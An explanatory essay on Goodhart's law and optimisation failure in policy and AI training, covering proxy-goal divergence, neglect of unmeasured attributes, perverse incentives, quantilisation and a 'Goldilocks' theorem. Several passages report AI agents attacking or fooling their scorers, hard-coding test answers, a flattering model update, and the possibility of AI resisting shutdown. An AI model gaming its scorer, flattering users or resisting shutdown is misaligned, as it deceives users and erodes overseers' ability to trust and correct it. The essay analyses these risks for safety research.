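An efficient solution can make things worse for four main reasons. Optimisation can select for errors in the measure, and people can neglect whatever the measure leaves out. Someone who controls the measure may gain from it. A rule can also change what an act means to the people the rule applies to.

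### Selecting errors

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In the simplest, which they call regressional, choosing the highest scores also means choosing errors that raised those scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually play less well than their height suggests, but probably still better than people picked at random. A coach who knows this can simply lower his expectations.

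The second kind, extremal, is more dangerous. Optimisation reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings are a poor guide to storm damage even if they were accurate on ordinary days. This is hard to anticipate because the error doesn't appear in data from ordinary days. If Gao and colleagues are right that their reward models failed on unfamiliar answers, that failure was extremal.

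The third kind, causal, occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to reflect. For example, altering pupils' grades doesn't change how much they have learned. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model that scores long answers higher can fail in the same way, since padding makes an answer longer but no more informative.

The fourth, adversarial, involves other people with goals of their own, and covers most of the policy cases.

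### Neglecting what nobody measures

Economists had studied neglect long before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled employees who divide their attention among several tasks, some hard to measure. A bonus for one task gives employees a reason to neglect the others, because time spent on those earns no bonus. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its employees respond strongly to incentives.

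Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between test practice and class discussion. If the school pays her even £1 extra per hour of test practice, she will spend all 40 hours on it. If pupils need both, the school is better off paying no bonus. She switches completely only because she is indifferent between the two. A teacher who enjoys discussion, or cares whether her pupils learn, would move only some of her time to test practice, and a small bonus might then be worthwhile.

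The English hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments to meet a target for new patients fits this model well. Both kinds of appointment needed the same doctors, but only those for new patients counted toward the target. The four-hour target mostly avoided the problem because starting treatment earlier improved both the measure and the care. Neglect is therefore a serious risk when measured and unmeasured work compete for the same time, but a much smaller one when the same effort improves both.

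Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a related model in which a person gives an AI system a goal that lists only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one didn't, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

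They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The goal lists only revenue and engagement. The table adds invented starting values and a lowest level of zero:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
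|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 (end) | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The website improves until all four attributes equal 5, and it becomes worse than it was at the start only at the very end. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers the true value by almost 2.

In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can push true value below any level if an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

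### When an incomplete goal does harm

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because attributes left out of the proxy may not be able to fall very far. In his example, true value is the sum of two attributes, say happiness and beauty, which both start at 2. A system that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty, so total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in this case, but optimising the proxy does no harm.

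The condition is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get. A school that neglects reading can do harm even though reading scores can't fall below zero.

Neth proposes two simpler conditions. The first is that the best possible state always includes more than the minimum of some unlisted attribute, so fully optimising the proxy can't give the best result. The second is that some unlisted attribute is above its minimum now, and any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

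He also measures the loss from maximising happiness alone against both the best possible result and the starting point. In his example, the best possible total is about 6.6. Maximising happiness alone falls about 2.4 short of that, but gains about 0.25 over a start of 2 and 2. From a start of 3 and 3, it would lose 1.75. If finding and pursuing the true goal would reduce the total by less than 2.4, doing so is better than using the proxy, even when the proxy beats doing nothing. This is a useful way to decide whether to use an easy but flawed measure, though in practice someone would have to estimate the loss.

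Neth's conditions are more plausible than compactness because they don't require potentially unlimited harm. But they describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and his model leaves out strategic behaviour. English hospitals never came close to reducing every unmeasured part of care to its minimum, so a gain from the four-hour target is consistent with his argument.

### Gains for whoever controls the measure

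One kind of adversarial failure is named after a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill for the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as doubtful history. In their version of the "cobra effect", an incentive leads somebody to change a cause of the measure that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was fixed. The chemical factories did this by making more waste gas, and their case is better documented than the cobra story.

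The gain need not be money. Hospital managers could keep their jobs by falsifying the four-hour records, but this was apparently rare. How people respond to such a temptation also depends on their honesty, on inspections and on whether they can improve the measure by doing useful work.

### Changing what an act means

In Haifa, the fine may have turned lateness from an imposition on the teacher into something parents could buy, or shown parents that they would face nothing worse than the fine. Neither effect required anyone to exploit an error or gain from the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's classification doesn't include this kind of failure because it covers only cases in which a proxy diverges from a goal.

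Inoculation prompting in AI partly parallels the parents' case. Describing a hack as allowed changed what else the models learned from it, but unlike the parents, the models hacked at least as readily when hacking was forbidden. The comparison shows only that the same act can have different effects depending on how a rule presents it, not that models have anything like parents' sense of obligation.

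### How far enforcers resemble AI training

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and whoever carries it out an agent. AI researchers have borrowed these terms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function with designing a contract, because in both cases it is hard to write rules that produce what people want.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that human agents can have interests that conflict with the principal's from the start, but an artificial agent has no inherent values. Any conflict with an artificial agent therefore arises because its designers can't specify its objective completely and correctly.

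Friedman's argument concerns human enforcers, so applying it to AI is a comparison and not his own claim. A police officer has bills to pay and a career to protect before any forfeiture law exists, and the law gives him a new way to serve those interests. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of an incentive as a sum:

agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's measure

The officer's original goal matters a great deal. It may include money, promotion or a wish to treat people fairly. The software that trains a language model has no original goal. It makes high-scoring answers more likely but doesn't benefit from high scores.

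Removing the gain while keeping the measure would test this difference. If forfeiture money goes to the state treasury, a police department can still count its seizures but has less reason to make them. No similar test is possible with a training algorithm, because it responds only to the score, and removing the score would end the training.

A trained agent is a harder case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy or fool their scorer, much like an officer who tampers with evidence to meet a quota. But their behaviour may have come partly from earlier training, not from interests that existed before any training. Many also helped other agents when doing so didn't improve their own scores, which Friedman's argument would not predict.

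The claim that artificial agents have no inherent values is therefore correct about where their aims come from, but it can mislead, because an already trained model may bring unintended habits to a new task. In the sum above, those habits take the place of the original goal.

Of the seven cases, forfeiture fits Friedman's mechanism best because police both choose what to seize and receive the proceeds. The rewards for convictions in eighteenth-century England fit too. The HFC-23 factories share the mechanism's central feature, since they controlled how much waste there was to pay for, but they were not punishing anybody. The four-hour target also gave managers something to gain, though most of the response seems to have been faster care.

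The other cases only resemble Friedman's. In Haifa, the parents who responded to the fine were paying it, not collecting it. OpenAI could gain from an update that users liked even if its bad advice harmed them, but there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted a flattering model, and it withdrew the update within days. Optimising against a reward model can make things worse without any self-interested party.

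### Remedies that reduce the gain

If the problem is that somebody gains from a punishment, a government can choose a more expensive one that leaves less to gain. This is why, in Dittmann's model, prison can be better than fines for serious crimes. But most documented abuses of fines involve lesser offences, such as traffic violations and walking in the roadway in Ferguson, and the model still finds fines the best punishment for lesser offences.

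Dittmann's official may also enforce the law too little, whereas Ferguson's police were under pressure to enforce it more. Dittmann's result is therefore little help against the abuses that have been found. Few people would want a city to imprison pedestrians instead of fining them, even if that stopped it from making money from them.

For these offences, it makes more sense to keep the fines and separate the decision from the gain. Forfeiture falls in between, because it mainly targets the drug trade but often takes small sums. Separation suits it too, since the police can still take a dealer's money, but it works only if the money can't return to them by another route, as it did through the federal sharing programme.

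With AI agents, there is no revenue to redirect, but developers can separate the agent from its scorer. If an agent can't read or change the tests, or alter the record of its work, it has fewer ways to raise its score without doing the task. This doesn't fix a bad test, and an agent that can guess the answers could still hard-code them.

Paying no more than cost is the best remedy for HFC-23, because it removes the profit from producing extra waste. English courts tried something similar after 1752 by reimbursing prosecutors' expenses, but attorneys allegedly inflated their claims. So this remedy requires someone who can check the costs, and an incinerator's costs are probably easier to check than those of a criminal investigation.

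None of this would have helped in Haifa, where the parents' response was the problem. The managers needed either no charge or a larger one.

### Measuring more, and updating the measure

When the problem is neglect, the remedy is to measure what was missing. Not everything has to be measured at once, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement are three times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so pursuing them is worthwhile. Once revenue and engagement reach 5 each, all four attributes are equally sensitive. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, so the goal should change.

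Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly choosing the most sensitive attributes improves the true value, provided the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and wastes no resources. If it could waste resources, it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

They can guarantee the best possible result only with a stricter method, in which the goal lists the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the system keeps everything else unchanged. In the website example, it might trade some diversity for revenue while holding engagement and well-being constant.

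Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. People who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The system would also have to avoid affecting things nobody can measure. These are strong objections to the guarantee, though not to updating a measure when its faults become clear.

He suggests, more modestly, that people stop optimising when they notice things getting worse, then look for a better proxy. They need to know only the direction of change, not its size. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But harm may appear late or have another cause, as with the decline in emergency departments after 2013. Neth adds that AI systems might resist being switched off.

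### Choosing at random among the better options

When optimisation selects errors, people can limit how hard they optimise, for example with early stopping or KL penalties. Jessica Taylor proposed another method, quantilisation, in 2016. A quantiliser takes ordinary options, such as the answers a language model gives before optimisation, ranks them by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses one of these at random.

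With a q of 1%, the system chooses at random from the top 1%. No option can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was originally, because the probability of choosing it is at most

original probability / q

The same limit applies to expected harm, as long as harm is never counted as negative. Suppose one ordinary option in a million would cause a disaster. Choosing from the top 1% raises the risk to at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous option gets a perfect proxy score. A system that always picked the highest-scoring option might choose a disaster every time.

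Quantilisation also protects better than a KL penalty against rare, enormous errors. In the earlier example, training could raise the frequency of a meaningless answer from once in a billion to once in 100 with only a small KL divergence. With a q of 1%, the answer would appear at most once in 10 million. Best-of-100 sampling has the same upper limit, because drawing 100 samples makes an answer at most 100 times as likely to appear. The protection therefore comes from limiting selection, not just from the final random choice.

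The method depends on ordinary options being safe. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about extremal failures, which occur under very hard optimisation but not among typical options. If an unoptimised chatbot already flatters users in a tenth of its answers, choosing from the top 1% by approval could produce nothing but flattery. The method also limits the risk only for a single choice. At a risk of one in 10,000 each time, 1,000 independent choices carry a combined risk of almost 10%. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the improvement, so someone still has to judge how much harm the ordinary options would do.

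### The Goldilocks theorem

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how capable an agent should be if its goal is only a rough proxy. The paper's ideal agent knows its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Its goal depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

Their first result is a minimum for how much information about people's wishes the proxy must contain if this agent is to be safe:

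information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D compares the lowest acceptable reward with the reward an agent would get by pursuing an unrelated goal, and it grows as the latter approaches zero. If the lowest acceptable reward is 0.5 and pursuing the unrelated goal yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

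That is not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues estimate a far larger one, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, because they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their conclusion that a safe goal is impractical therefore depends heavily on estimates that don't come from the theorem.

It also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other outcome. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Real reward models presumably fall between these extremes, since they learn from some answers how to judge others but sometimes judge wrongly. Both versions also assume that what people want is independent of which outcomes the agent can achieve, and that the goal stays fixed.

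Marklund and colleagues call their result for less capable agents "Goldilocks' Law". Their baseline is a random choice among the plans that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or people's wishes. The limited agent can move away from this baseline, but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. The weight λ that it gives the proxy reward sets the optimisation pressure. The theorem is that, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than the baseline. The theorem requires a finite number of plans and outcomes, and some chance that the plans differ in how good they really are.

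Suppose there are two such plans, worth 0.6 and 0.4, and nobody can tell which is better. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5. A proxy that picks the better plan 51% of the time raises this to 0.502, so even a very poor proxy can help if these two plans are the only options. If a more capable agent could find a third plan that the proxy wrongly scored highest, using the same proxy might lead to a disaster.

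The theorem shows that a useful proxy and a useful λ exist, but not how to find them or how large the improvement will be. It also doesn't show that every proxy has a safe setting. Beating an uninformed choice may be a low standard. An untrained robot would probably fall over, so a slightly better one could still be useless. The standard is higher for software that helps run an electricity grid, because doing nothing would leave the existing human operators in charge.

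*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and calls for a general limit on optimising general-purpose AI, either by stopping training with a safety margin or by restricting how complex a model can be. This follows if optimisation by default eventually makes results worse and the harm could not be undone. With ordinary reward models, optimisation often brings worthwhile gains before results get worse, and a limit set too low would lose them.

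Limits of this kind also do little about a gain, since extra HFC-23 waste stayed just as profitable up to the cap.
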